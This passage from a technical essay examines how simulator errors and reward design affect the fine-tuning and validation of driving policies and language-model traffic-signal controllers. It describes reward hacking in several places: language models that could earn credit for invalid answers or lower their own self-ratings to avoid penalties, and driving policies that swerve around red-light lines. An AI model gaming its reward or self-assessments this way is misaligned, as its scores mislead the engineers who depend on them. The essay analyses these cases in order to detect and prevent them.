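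Simulated traffic can also be called "realistic" on much weaker evidence than this. *RIFT* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned simulated drivers in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a physical vehicle model. The drivers start from Pluto, a planner that was trained on real recordings and proposes several trajectories at a time. Fine-tuning changes only the part that chooses among the proposals. It simulates each one a short way ahead, scores it for collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane-keeping and speed, and compares it with the average of its group. The fine-tuned drivers covered 995 units of distance, compared with 564 for Pluto. They also had 6.83 collisions per kilometre, compared with 5.06 for Pluto, but this difference may be noise because the spread between runs was about 2.6.

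CARLA contains no recorded human driving to compare with, so Chen and colleagues measured realism by comparing the drivers' speeds with CARLA's preset target speeds and by testing how closely speeds and accelerations follow a normal distribution. They call normality a simplifying assumption and cite traffic studies to support it. The assumption is odd for a street with traffic lights, where speeds have two peaks because many cars are stopped and most of the others are near the speed limit. By the speed measures, the fine-tuned drivers were more realistic than Pluto. A variant with a more conventional training rule had only 2.03 collisions per kilometre, but its speeds counted as less realistic.

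When the method looked ahead to test a proposal, the other vehicles carried on without reacting. The same team then addressed this fault in *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which lets those vehicles update their predicted movements at every step and also lets the driver under training replan. Collisions fell from 6.83 to 3.95 per kilometre, while distance covered and speed realism hardly changed. The other vehicles' reactions explain only part of the fall, since replanning alone reduced collisions to 4.97 per kilometre. With a single prediction at the start, the figure was 3.41, lower than with the full method, but those drivers left the road far more often.

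Even 3.95 collisions per kilometre means one about every 250 m. The scenarios are designed to bring vehicles together, so their crash rate should be higher than in ordinary traffic, where people drive hundreds of thousands of kilometres between reported crashes. The simulated drivers may be useful for stress tests, but a policy trained with them as a model of real drivers would learn the wrong idea of how often people crash and how much room they leave.

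### Reactions to actions that nobody took

Training requires knowing what traffic would have followed a different action, which a recording doesn't show. *CausalSim*, a study of video streaming, measured the harm from ignoring this problem, using more data than any traffic study is likely to have.

A streaming service sends video in pieces a few seconds long, and an algorithm picks the picture quality of each piece. If pieces arrive too slowly, the video stalls. To test a new algorithm, engineers commonly replay recorded download speeds and assume that the new algorithm's choices would not have changed them. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that these choices do change download speeds. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a small, low-quality piece takes longer to download per megabyte than a large, high-quality one on the same line.

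Traffic at a green light behaves in much the same way. Under the 90-second plan of the example junction, each phase lasts 45 s, of which 5 s are lost, and 20 vehicles cross, or 0.44 per second. That rate is accurate only for long greens. An engineer who replays it under the 27-second plan will expect 5.9 vehicles to cross per phase, but only about 4.2 will, because the 5 s of lost time now come out of a 13 s phase. Since 4.7 vehicles arrive between one green and the next, the junction will jam when the engineer expects it to cope.

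The streaming data came from Puffer, a research service that randomly assigned one of five algorithms to each of more than 230,000 sessions. Alomar and colleagues left out one algorithm at a time and predicted its stall rate from the sessions of the other four. The replay simulator's predictions were off by 49 to 68%. A neural network that learned the player's behaviour from data, but still took the recorded speed as given, was off by 29 to 187%. *CausalSim*'s method was off by 2 to 28%.

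In about 30% of the pairings, the recorded and the simulated algorithm chose similar picture qualities, and all three simulators did well. The two baselines got worse as the choices diverged, and their predictions resembled results from the algorithm that had collected the data much more than results from the one they were supposed to simulate. A simulator can therefore pass every test on actions close to the recorded ones and still be wrong about the increasingly different actions a policy takes during fine-tuning.

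The correction relies on the random assignment of algorithms, which makes the lines equally good on average in every group. In the simplest case, download speed is the product of a factor for the chosen quality and the hidden condition of the line. If high-quality pieces average 6 megabits per second and low-quality ones 4, the factor for high quality is 1.5 times the factor for low quality, so a session that got 2 megabits per second with low quality would have got about 3 with high. The full method uses neural networks. One estimates the hidden condition, and another predicts from that estimate which algorithm was running. Training continues until the predictions are no better than chance.

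A road authority could collect similar data by choosing among a few signal plans at random each day. The method also requires that the hidden conditions do not depend on the plan chosen. This assumption seems reasonable at one junction over a few weeks, but it fails if drivers learn to avoid the junction, because the plan then changes demand.

Alomar and colleagues also trained new streaming policies in each simulator, but only in an artificial environment whose true behaviour they knew. The recordings came from a cautious algorithm that mostly chose low quality, which led to low measured speeds. The two baseline simulators treated those speeds as a property of the line, so high quality looked risky and the trained policies avoided it. These policies used about 200 kilobits per second less than policies trained in the true environment. Policies trained in *CausalSim* came close to those trained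 in the true environment, but with 5.9 s of extra stalling per hour.

Here the error made the policies too cautious. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the policies exploited no flaws in the simulator and would have looked safe in a trial. At the junction, replaying data from long green phases has the opposite effect, making frequent switching look better than it is.

### Ranking policies as the road ranks them

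A simulator used for training has to identify the better of two policies, so the most direct check is to run several policies in the simulator and on real traffic and compare the rankings. On Puffer, an algorithm called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than another, BBA. Alomar and colleagues searched more than 150 settings for BOLA1, and *CausalSim* predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the best new version. The replay simulator predicted that every version of BOLA1 would stall more than BBA. When Puffer ran the new version on real users, BBA stalled 43% more, so anyone relying on the replay simulator would have rejected the better policy. This is one deployment of one algorithm, and *CausalSim* elsewhere ranked two nearly equal algorithms in the wrong order.

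How much such a check can reveal depends on which policies it compares. At the junction, a 67-second cycle gives less delay than the old 90-second one both in the simulator and on the road. Adding a 50-second cycle exposes the simulator's error, because it has the lowest delay of the three in the simulator but the highest on the road. Trying it on the road would delay each driver by only 1.6 s more than the old plan. The most useful policy to add is therefore one slightly further in the direction training is moving.

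Road trials can cover only a handful of policies, and training constantly produces new ones. Dann and colleagues therefore ask what should match between the simulator and real traffic for the simulator to be right about untried policies. They compare four criteria, ranging from very strict to nearly worthless.

The strictest criterion is *trajectory closeness*: under every policy, each possible sequence of events must have nearly the same probability in the simulator as in reality. A simulator that met it would predict returns accurately for any reward, but most systems can't be simulated that closely, and much of the effort would go into details that affect no decision. The paper's example is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that omits the static fails the criterion, even though it gives every policy exactly the right return.

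*One-step matching* compares only the next state, given the present state and action. If it held everywhere, it would also imply trajectory closeness. In practice, it is required only in the situations that relevant policies reach. *Policy-value matching* requires every policy's simulated return to be within some margin $\epsilon$ of its real return, without comparing individual events. This is enough to rank two policies correctly when their simulated returns differ by more than $2\epsilon$. But measuring it directly would require running every policy on the road.

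The weakest criterion requires only that the *best achievable return* be the same in the simulator and in real traffic. Meeting it is of little use, as the example junction shows. If the engineer adds 15.2 s to every simulated delay, the best simulated delay becomes 27.9 s, which matches the best real delay. The simulator then meets the criterion, but the 27-second cycle still has the lowest simulated delay.

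Dann and colleagues settle on one-step errors, averaged with weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart the real and simulated probabilities of the next state are, and $\mu$ puts the weight on the states and actions that policies of interest reach. An engineer can estimate this weighted error from ordinary recorded transitions, without a road trial for every policy, as long as the recordings cover those states. By an argument like the simulation lemma, a small weighted error limits the gap between a policy's real and simulated returns. At the junction, weights taken from recordings of the 90-second plan would understate the simulator's error under the 27-second plan.

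Training changes $\mu$, so the engineer has to keep recomputing the weights during training and collect new measurements in traffic conditions the policy has started to reach.

### What regulators require

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and includes principles for judging the credibility of simulation tools used as safety evidence. The principles cover what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what expertise their users need, and whether they suit the intended purpose. Manufacturers must document all this and validate the tools against physical tests.

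The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international agreements on vehicle rules, has published guidelines with the same framework. It also attached similar principles to UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, which took effect in 2024. It scheduled a vote on a global regulation on automated driving systems for June 2026. New UN regulations take effect at least about six months after notification, so this one would not be binding in late 2026 even if the vote took place on schedule.

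These rules treat simulation mainly as a way to test a finished vehicle. A simulator that predicts the behaviour of one fixed driving policy well enough for that purpose may still be unsuitable for training the next one, because training will steer the policy towards the situations that the validation tests left out. The fitness-for-purpose requirement gives an assessor grounds to ask about this. If the manufacturer trained the policy in the same simulator that supplies the safety evidence, the assessor has good reason to want physical tests in the situations that the trained policy brings about.

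## Feeding simulated outcomes back into fine-tuning

A simulated rollout produces a list of outcomes, such as queue lengths and delays, which a training method turns into changes to the policy's weights. A single wrong outcome can do much more damage under some methods than under others, so the choice of method affects how easily a policy learns the simulator's errors.

Signal controllers built on language models are useful for comparing the methods because several groups have trained similar models for this task, mostly on the same traffic data and in the same simulator, CityFlow. At each decision, a program describes the junction in words, for example three cars waiting in the eastern through lane and 38 in the western one. The model writes a short analysis and then names a signal phase. This approach is appealing because people can read a reason for every decision, but Jacob, Liu and colleagues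 (2026) caution in *OracleTSC* that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

Without task-specific training, a small language model can control traffic signals worse than random choice does. In *DGLight*, Yu (2026) ran the general-purpose model Llama3-8b in the CityFlow simulator with traffic data from Jinan, China. The average trip took 1,064 s, compared with 598 s with randomly chosen phases and 482 s under a fixed timetable.

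### Imitating the best decisions

The simplest method keeps the decisions with the best simulated outcomes and trains the policy to reproduce them. It needs a controller that already makes good decisions at least sometimes. In *LLMLight*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 control simulated traffic and scored its decisions with a *critic*, a network they had trained in the simulator to estimate the return following each phase. They kept only the answers in which GPT-4 had chosen the phase with the highest estimate, and trained a smaller model, LightGPT, to reproduce them.

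LightGPT performed about as well as its teacher. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts*, report average travel times for the two models that differ by less than 4% on each of five traffic datasets from Jinan and Hangzhou. This is still useful, because a small model is much cheaper to run at every junction.

Yuan, Lai and Liu (2026) also selected for brevity in *CoLLMLight*. They had GPT-4o write several analyses of different lengths for the same situation, each followed by a decision. They kept the shortest analysis that led to the lowest average queue in the simulator over the longer term.

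Selecting the decisions with the best outcomes also selects some that were lucky or benefited from a simulator error, and the policy learns from all of them as equally good examples. If the simulator assumes too little lost time at each phase change, the selected examples will change phase more often than the teacher's answers as a whole. The damage is limited because the examples contain only decisions that the teacher made, so the policy is unlikely to learn an exploit that the teacher never found.

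### Policy gradients on the return

A policy-gradient method needs no teacher. The policy acts, and training makes each action more likely if the return was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the actual and expected return is the *advantage* $A$. Because the policy learns from its own attempts, it can find better decisions than any teacher would make, but it can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator in ways no teacher would try.

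Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, limits how far one update can go. It maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. If an action with a probability of 10% has a positive advantage, the formula gives no further credit once the probability reaches 12%. Ten such updates in a row can still take it to about 62%. If a simulator error keeps making an action look good, PPO will therefore learn the mistake more slowly, but it will learn it.

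It is harder to work out which decision deserves the credit. With a decision every ten seconds, 360 decisions contribute to the delay measured over an hour. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding each decision only for the drop in the number of standing vehicles by the time of the next decision. Each reward then depends on fewer simulated steps, so simulator errors have less time to build up. However, a phase change starts with five seconds of yellow, half the time the reward covers, and a change that reduces delay a minute later may receive a low reward.

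With this reward alone, fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B cut the average travel time at a simulated junction in Hangzhou from 595 to 391 s. Two additions cut it further, to 147 s. One was a "hurdle", a constant that Jacob and colleagues subtract from every reward so that very small improvements count as failures. The other was a bonus for consistency. The model answers the same question eight times and gets a larger reward if the answers agree, provided the queue has dropped by more than the hurdle. The bonus makes the model commit sooner to actions that score well in the simulator, whether or not those scores are accurate.

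The hurdle helped a surprising amount. In theory, subtracting a constant from every reward changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction, and Jacob and colleagues compare it to a standard technique for reducing noise. With a smaller model, raising the hurdle from 3.5 to 3.7 cut the travel time from 498 to 204 s. Such a large effect from such a small change suggests that luck in individual training runs accounts for part of the improvement.

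Even the 147 s is longer than the 104 to 117 s that three conventional neural networks achieved on the same data. At a simulated junction in Cologne, fine-tuning cut the travel time from 74 to 53 s, close to the conventional networks' results. All these results come from LibSignal, a simulation benchmark built on recorded traffic demand.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined PPO with imitation to train a driving policy. The policy works directly from camera images, so the simulator has to produce realistic ones. They selected recordings of risky, dense traffic and reconstructed each scene by *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that can be rendered from new viewpoints. The policy first learned from human driving. Training then alternated between PPO steps in the reconstructions and further imitation steps, which kept the policy's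 driving similar to human driving.

The policy received penalties for hitting a moving road user or a fixed object, and for deviating too far from the human driver's path or heading. Any of these events ended the rollout, because the simulated camera images become unreliable afterwards. In reconstructions of scenes it had not trained on, the policy's collision rate was about a third that of policies trained by imitation alone.

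Other road users in these reconstructions follow their recorded paths. Gao and colleagues' collision penalty applies even when the policy brakes early and a replayed car hits it from behind. Their training also attributes collisions with moving road users to acceleration and braking but not to steering, so the policy would probably learn from such a crash to brake less. The test scenes used replayed traffic too, so the lower collision rate is little evidence of how the policy would perform around drivers who react.

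### Comparing several actions in the same situation

PPO usually needs an extra network to predict the expected return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yu used for *DGLight*, does without one. It samples several answers to the same situation and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy at the crossroads tries four actions, and the reward is minus the number of cars standing 30 seconds later. The true rewards are −12, −10, −10 and −8. Their mean is −10 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training correctly makes the last action more likely and the first less likely.

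Suppose the first action requires an extra phase change, and the simulator underestimates the time this takes, so it scores the action −7 instead of −12. The mean rises to −8.75, the standard deviation falls to 1.30, and the advantages become 1.35, −0.96, −0.96 and 0.58. Training now reinforces the worst action most. It also discourages the two middling actions, which the simulator scored correctly, because they now fall below the group's average.

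Suppose the actions are four different phases, each with a probability of 25%. One update adds a tenth of each phase's advantage to its logit, the number from which the network computes the probability. With correct rewards, the worst phase falls to 21.6% and the best rises to 28.7%. With the error, the worst phase rises to 28.5% and the best to only 26.4%, so the true average reward falls from −10 to −10.04 instead of improving to −9.86. The loss is small, but every later update with the same error adds to it.

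An error that affects all four actions equally cancels out when the mean is subtracted. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier, because a tiny simulator error can decide what the policy learns when the actions are almost equally good. For example, rewards of −10.02, −10, −10 and −9.98 give exactly the same advantages as the original rewards, although a difference of 0.02 cars is negligible.

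Other methods respond differently to the wrong score. After the imitation stage, Yuan and colleagues used PPO with a very simple reward for each decision. They simulated every available phase, and the policy received +1 if it had chosen the one with the lowest long-term queue and −1 otherwise. Lai and colleagues found it hard to get PPO to converge and used a ranking loss instead, whose main term is

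$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{q_i > q_j} e^{\,p_j - p_i}\Big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the critic's score for answer $i$, and $p_i$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the pieces of text in that answer. The loss falls as higher-scored answers become more likely than lower-scored ones. Applied to the four actions, the methods give these training signals:

| Method | With correct scores | With the first action scored −7 |
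|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best | copy the fourth | copy the first |
| +1 for the best, −1 otherwise | −1, −1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Ranking | fourth, then second and third, then first | first, then fourth, then second and third |
| GRPO | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 1.35, −0.96, −0.96, 0.58 |

All four methods now favour the worst action. GRPO and ranking still give the truly best action some credit, whereas the +1/−1 reward penalises it as heavily as the others. A smaller error, such as −11 instead of −12, would change only the GRPO row, because the actions would stay in the same order.

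Yuan and colleagues also reward the written analysis, but their scoring looks doubtful. They multiply the +1 or −1 for the decision by a factor that is higher if the analysis is short and if the model itself rates it as useful. After a wrong decision the score is negative, so a short analysis rated useful gets a large penalty, while one of maximum length rated useless gets none. This may be deliberate, since a wrong decision can be a sign that the model needed to think longer. But it also means the model can reduce its penalties by lowering its own ratings, without changing the traffic.

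*CoLLMLight* was trained on synthetic traffic and then tested on data from New York, Jinan and Hangzhou. On one New York network, its average travel time was 1,000 s, against 1,187 s for *LLMLight*. In Jinan, the two differed by less than a second. The real data supplied the demand and the road networks, but CityFlow simulated the drivers in both training and testing, so an error in how they start or follow one another would have affected both.

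### Scoring with a frozen critic

Simulating every candidate action takes a lot of computing. A trained critic can score all of them at once. *DGLight* uses a critic based on CoLight, an earlier signal controller that takes neighbouring junctions into account. Yu trained it in CityFlow on one set of Hangzhou data, then froze it, so its weights no longer changed. Training a critic $Q$ means reducing the average of

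$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The target is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. With Yu's discount factor of 0.8, rewards more than a few minutes ahead count for very little.

During fine-tuning, the language model writes four answers for each situation, and the critic scores the phases they name. The CityFlow simulator then runs the highest-scoring phase. Yu stores the critic's estimates for all phases, so GRPO can later score any new answer to the same situation without running the simulator again.

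The critic therefore passes the simulator's errors on to the policy, along with its own. The maximum in the formula tends to select estimates that are too high, for the same reason that the best of twenty checkpoints looks better than it is. As the policy changes, it also encounters traffic that the critic never trained on. If an engineer corrects the lost time in the simulator, the critic's scores stay wrong until someone retrains it.

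In Yu's tests, most of the improvement came from the earlier training. LightGPT had already cut travel time on the Jinan data from 1,064 to 277.4 s, and *DGLight*, which started from LightGPT, cut it to 275.9 s. On the other four datasets, the change was less than a second, and on the Hangzhou data used to train the critic, travel time rose slightly. The critic probably had little to add, since CoLight itself, used as a controller, had longer travel times than LightGPT on all five datasets.

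Yu also tried scoring actions by direct simulation. This version copies the simulator's current state, runs four combinations of phases across the whole network for three or six decisions, and gives each phase the average score of the combinations that contain it. Its travel times were worse than LightGPT's on every dataset. With 12 or 16 junctions and only four combinations, the score for a phase at one junction depends mostly on what happened at the others. Direct simulation avoids the critic's errors, but the noise in its scores seems to have outweighed that benefit here.

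One of Yu's settings could also reward invalid answers. The critic's reward is −0.25 times the queue length, so an accurate critic's estimates are negative whenever there is a queue, but an answer that names no valid phase receives 0. If three valid answers score −12, −10 and −10 and an invalid one scores 0, the invalid answer gets an advantage of 1.71 and the valid ones get negative advantages. This would be reward hacking, and a better simulator could not prevent it. LightGPT had already learned the answer format, so this may rarely have happened, and the results show no sign of a collapse.

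### Retraining on failures

Engineers can collect the failures and train on corrected versions instead of scoring every decision. Guo and colleagues did this with their signal controller, HeraldLight, which chooses the phase and the length of the green, up to 40 seconds. When one of its answers fails, ChatGPT writes a corrected version. A ranking loss like the one in *LLMLight* then trains the model to prefer the correction. The score does not include simulated delay.

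CityFlow's errors can still enter HeraldLight's prompts, which include recommended green times based on how long simulated queues take to clear. If simulated drivers start too promptly, the recommended greens will be too short for real drivers, and ChatGPT has no road measurements that would reveal the error.

Guo and colleagues tested HeraldLight only in CityFlow and report a 20% reduction in average travel time. Much of HeraldLight's advantage over controllers with fixed 30-second greens probably comes from its variable green times. DynamicLight, a conventional learned controller that also varies green times, came within 0.5 to 5.7% of HeraldLight's travel times on the Jinan and Hangzhou data and had shorter average waiting times on all five datasets.

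A crash doesn't show what a driving policy should have done instead. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for a better move among the policy's other options. Their planner chooses each move from a library of 4,096 short trajectories. They run it in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, and look for collisions, departures from the road, near misses and clear disagreements with the human driver. For a collision or a departure from the road, they also examine the preceding four seconds, because the decisive mistake usually happens earlier.

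At each of these earlier moments, a set of rules scores up to 1,024 trajectories for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. The best-scoring trajectories become the training targets. If none is acceptable, the moment is discarded because it was already too late to recover. While the car is close to the human driver's path, the human's behaviour counts for 80% of the score. It is ignored once the car is far from that path, because it no longer fits the situation. Old corrections are stored and reused in later rounds so that the policy doesn't forget them.

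Five rounds of fine-tuning raised the planner's score from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of 272 difficult scenes. The first round made the planner safer but much more hesitant. Its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7, then recovered to 91.8 in later rounds. Without the memory and the other safeguards against forgetting, the planner's overall score reached 79.5 in the fourth round and then dropped to 76.2.

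Collecting failures finds only situations that look bad in the simulator, so it misses successful exploits, which look good. The simulator will also cause some of the failures itself. After a rear-end crash with a replayed car, for example, a "correction" could teach the policy to avoid sensible braking. Before failures become training data, someone has to check, at least on a sample, whether the policy or the simulator caused them.

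### How validation loses its independence

Gong and colleagues collected failures from the same benchmark scenes on which they reported the final scores. The score of 83.5 therefore measures how well the planner handles 272 scenes after five rounds of training on its failures in them. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they moved the same way in every round.

There is some evidence that the planner learned more than the individual scenes. Training on the human drivers' behaviour in the same scenes raised the score by only 0.1 points, so exposure to the scenes alone was not enough. Training on the corrections still raised the score, from 65.3 to 78.4, when simulated drivers who could react replaced the recorded traffic. But this test used the same roads and starting situations, and the 13-point gain was smaller than the 23-point gain with recorded traffic. A clean test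 would use scenes that produced no corrections.

Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 200 validation scenarios, and an engineer trains it on those 20. It then fails in only two of the 200. The failure rate seems to have dropped from 10% to 1%, but the policy might still fail in 16 of 200 new scenarios, or 8%. Because the validation set has become training data, its score now mostly measures how well the policy learned the corrections.

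Using a validation set to choose between policies also makes it less reliable as a test, even if nobody trains on it. Jacob and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 720 simulated seconds and reported the one with the shortest queue in what they call a held-out test episode. They used the same episode to select the checkpoint and to score it, so the score is probably too good. For the hurdle that gave the 147 s result, they mention a travel time of 293 s in a "representative training episode". Part of that difference may be because the policy was still learning, but a fresh episode would have shown how much was luck. Gong and colleagues are more careful. They treat the result after a fixed five rounds as the main one and label the best of ten rounds, 86.5, as a sign of what might be possible.

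Tuning by hand has the same effect more slowly. Each time an engineer looks at the validation score and adjusts a reward weight or a hurdle, some information about the validation scenarios enters the policy.

### Training, selection and sealed scenarios

The remedy is to divide the scenarios into three sets before training starts.

| Set | Permitted use | When to replace scenarios |
|---|---|---|
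| Training | Train on them as often as needed | Add new ones at any time, including failures from the other sets |
| Selection | Compare checkpoints, tune settings, decide when to stop | Move a scenario to training before anyone trains on it, and draw a new one |
| Sealed test | Run the finished policy once and report the result | Retire the whole batch once its result has influenced any change |

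Training and test scenarios should be split by place and day, because two rollouts of the same junction on the same Tuesday are nearly the same scenario. CoLight's results in Hangzhou show how closely a policy can fit its training traffic. Its average travel time was 323 s in Yu's comparison, where it was trained directly on the Hangzhou data, but 530 s on what appear to be the same data when Yuan and colleagues trained it on synthetic traffic. Both results come from CityFlow, so differences between simulated and real drivers can't explain the gap.

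When a scenario moves from selection to training, its near-copies have to move too. The replacement should be drawn at random from the same source, because engineers who pick by hand may choose cases that the policy already handles. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so engineers need to run the previous best checkpoint on the new selection set.

Engineers should write down the policy version, the measures, the number of runs and the pass mark for the sealed test before they look at any results. If the policy fails and they fix it, they need a new sealed batch to test the fix, and can use the old one for training. Throwing out a failed scenario because of a simulator error is fair only if someone examines the passed scenarios just as critically, since simulator errors can also produce passes.

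A sealed batch has to be large enough to show that failures are rare. If a policy passes all $n$ independent scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Passing all 300 scenarios in a batch is therefore evidence, at that confidence level, that the policy fails in less than 1% of scenarios of that kind. A team with 3,000 scenarios might use 1,800 for training and 300 for selection, and keep three sealed batches of 300, one for each final test.

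Testing a policy on new scenarios in the same simulator can show that it has memorised its training traffic, but not that it relies on a simulator error. The 27-second signal plan, for example, would pass every sealed test in a simulator with a lost time of 2 s. At least one sealed batch should therefore run in a different simulator that nobody has used for training or selection. In the benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, policies train in CityFlow and run in SUMO. This helps only if the two simulators have different errors, because the plan will still pass if both let drivers start too quickly.

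## Finding out whether a policy exploits its simulator

Fine-tuning has cut the simulated delay at the example junction from 23.2 to 12.7 s, and an engineer has to decide whether the improvement would hold on a real road. Before trying the new plan there, the engineer can watch the highest-scoring rollouts, run the policy in a second simulator, change one simulator detail at a time, and plot the training score against a sealed test as updates accumulate. Each check can miss some exploits, and a bad result doesn't always mean the policy is exploiting a simulator error.

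### Watching the highest-scoring rollouts

An exploit raises the score, so the highest-scoring rollouts are the ones to watch first. Sorting the roundabout rollouts by return would have put the blocked entrance near the top. It also helps to watch a few rollouts from before fine-tuning, because new behaviour is easier to notice by comparison.

Watching failures serves a different purpose, to find errors that make the simulator too harsh. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a self-play simulator built at Apple. One training run covers 1.6 billion km of driving and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Once the policies hardly ever crashed, rare bugs caused most of the remaining incidents. The team watched videos of collisions and of cars leaving the road, fixed the bugs they found, retrained,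 and found more. Many of the last off-road events came from gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than 1 mm wide. During training, the simulator now treats any point within 15 cm of the road as on the road, so it also fails to penalise a car whose corner really is up to 15 cm over the edge.

An animation seen from above can hide how harshly a car brakes and steers. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, studied policies trained in PufferDrive, a fast simulator for self-play. Its standard controls allow a car to go from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. The trained policies avoided collisions by braking and steering abruptly at the last moment. In far more than a quarter of their steps, they exceeded limits based on the extremes of human driving, mostly in *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. The worst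 jerk was about 46 times the limit. The animation shows only a rectangle that slows down in time, and the collision rate looks excellent. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore built a viewer that plots each car's acceleration and jerk next to the animation and marks excessive values in red.

Watching rollouts can reveal exploits that look strange, but many exploits look normal. The 27-second signal plan would pass this check. The queues clear, no vehicles block the way, and the cars pull away when the light turns green. They do so too promptly, but only someone who already suspected the lost time was wrong would notice.

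### Running the policy in a second simulator

A policy that depends on an error in one simulator should do worse in a simulator without that error. Testing the policy in a second simulator will miss errors that both share, and it can also raise false alarms, as a University of Tartu study shows.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in PufferDrive without any human driving data, and hope eventually to run them in a real car in Tartu. Their training map covers 436 km of the city's lanes. In each episode, 32 vehicles, ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus, start in an area of 200 by 200 m, some of them parked. The moving ones earn reward for reaching waypoints and keeping to their lane, and lose it for collisions, harsh acceleration and crossing a red light. The team trained two small networks, one of a type called Deep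 Sets and one Transformer, for eight to ten days each. They then tested both in CARLA and in Waymax, a simulator based on drives recorded by Waymo, and compared the results with Gigaflow's:

| Benchmark (maximum 100) | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
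| Waymax, combined score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The Transformer seems to have learned more than tricks, despite a driving score of 29 against 93. It completed 84% of the distance on the Leaderboard routes, and penalties for infractions brought its score down to 29. Running red lights was by far its most common infraction. Its collision record in CARLA was broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of these red-light violations. In PufferDrive, a traffic light is a coloured line across the road, and a car that crosses it on red loses up to 1 point. In about 16% of the violations, or roughly 18, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line, which spanned only the lane entering the junction. The reward also penalises driving against the direction of a lane, but by no more than about 0.025 points per tenth of a second. The penalty for two seconds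 on the wrong side is therefore at most about 0.5 points, half the largest penalty for crossing the line.

The researchers call this reward hacking. The term fits because the gap in the penalty would remain even if the traffic were perfectly realistic. They suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red.

In the other 84% or so, the car had crossed the stop line legally, and the light turned red while it was still entering the junction. Training did not penalise this, because the car was already past the line. CARLA seems to count it as a violation unless the car is completely inside the junction when the light changes. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it does not fit well with Gigaflow's results. Gigaflow had hardly any red-light violations in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its traffic lights and penalties worked in much the same way.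 Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, which may have helped.

If the hypothesis is right, the policy followed one rule in training and then failed a test of a different rule. Failure in a second simulator therefore does not by itself prove exploitation. An engineer has to check whether the behaviour behind each failure gave the policy an advantage in training that it should not have had. Driving round the stop line did, but being halfway into the junction when the light changed did not. Counting all 110 violations as exploits would have overstated the problem about sixfold, and might have led to a penalty that teaches the car to brake hard at every yellow light.

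The 117 stop-sign violations the team watched had another cause. Their map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line. Since give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers deliberately set no penalty for passing the line without stopping. In 62% of the violations, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, about 16 cases, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of these violations come from a rule missing from the training, but the dangerous ones are bad driving under any rule.

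Failures in a second simulator can also come from flaws in that simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their Gigaflow policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, whose scoring rules partly contradict one another. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it and strongly rewards progress. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The team put nine of them down to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The recorded human drives have a higher collision rate in Waymax (0.61%) than Gigaflow does (0.43%). At rates this low, the results mostly reflect flaws in the test. The team was judging its own policy, but it published videos of every reported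 infraction, so others can check its judgements.

Gigaflow's best-known result, more than 3 million km between incidents, is weak evidence of whether the policy exploits its simulator. The result comes from that same simulator, with every car driven by a copy of the same policy in its most cautious setting.

### Changing one simulator detail at a time

A second simulator differs from the first in hundreds of ways, so a failure there doesn't reveal which difference matters. Changing a single detail in the training simulator and rerunning the same policy does. The engineer at the junction might try longer lost times, with these results from the same delay formula as before:

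| Lost time per cycle | Delay with the old 90 s plan | Delay with the new 27 s plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s (training value) | 23.2 s | 12.7 s |
| 4 s | 24.6 s | 17.8 s |
| 6 s | 26.1 s | 31.8 s |

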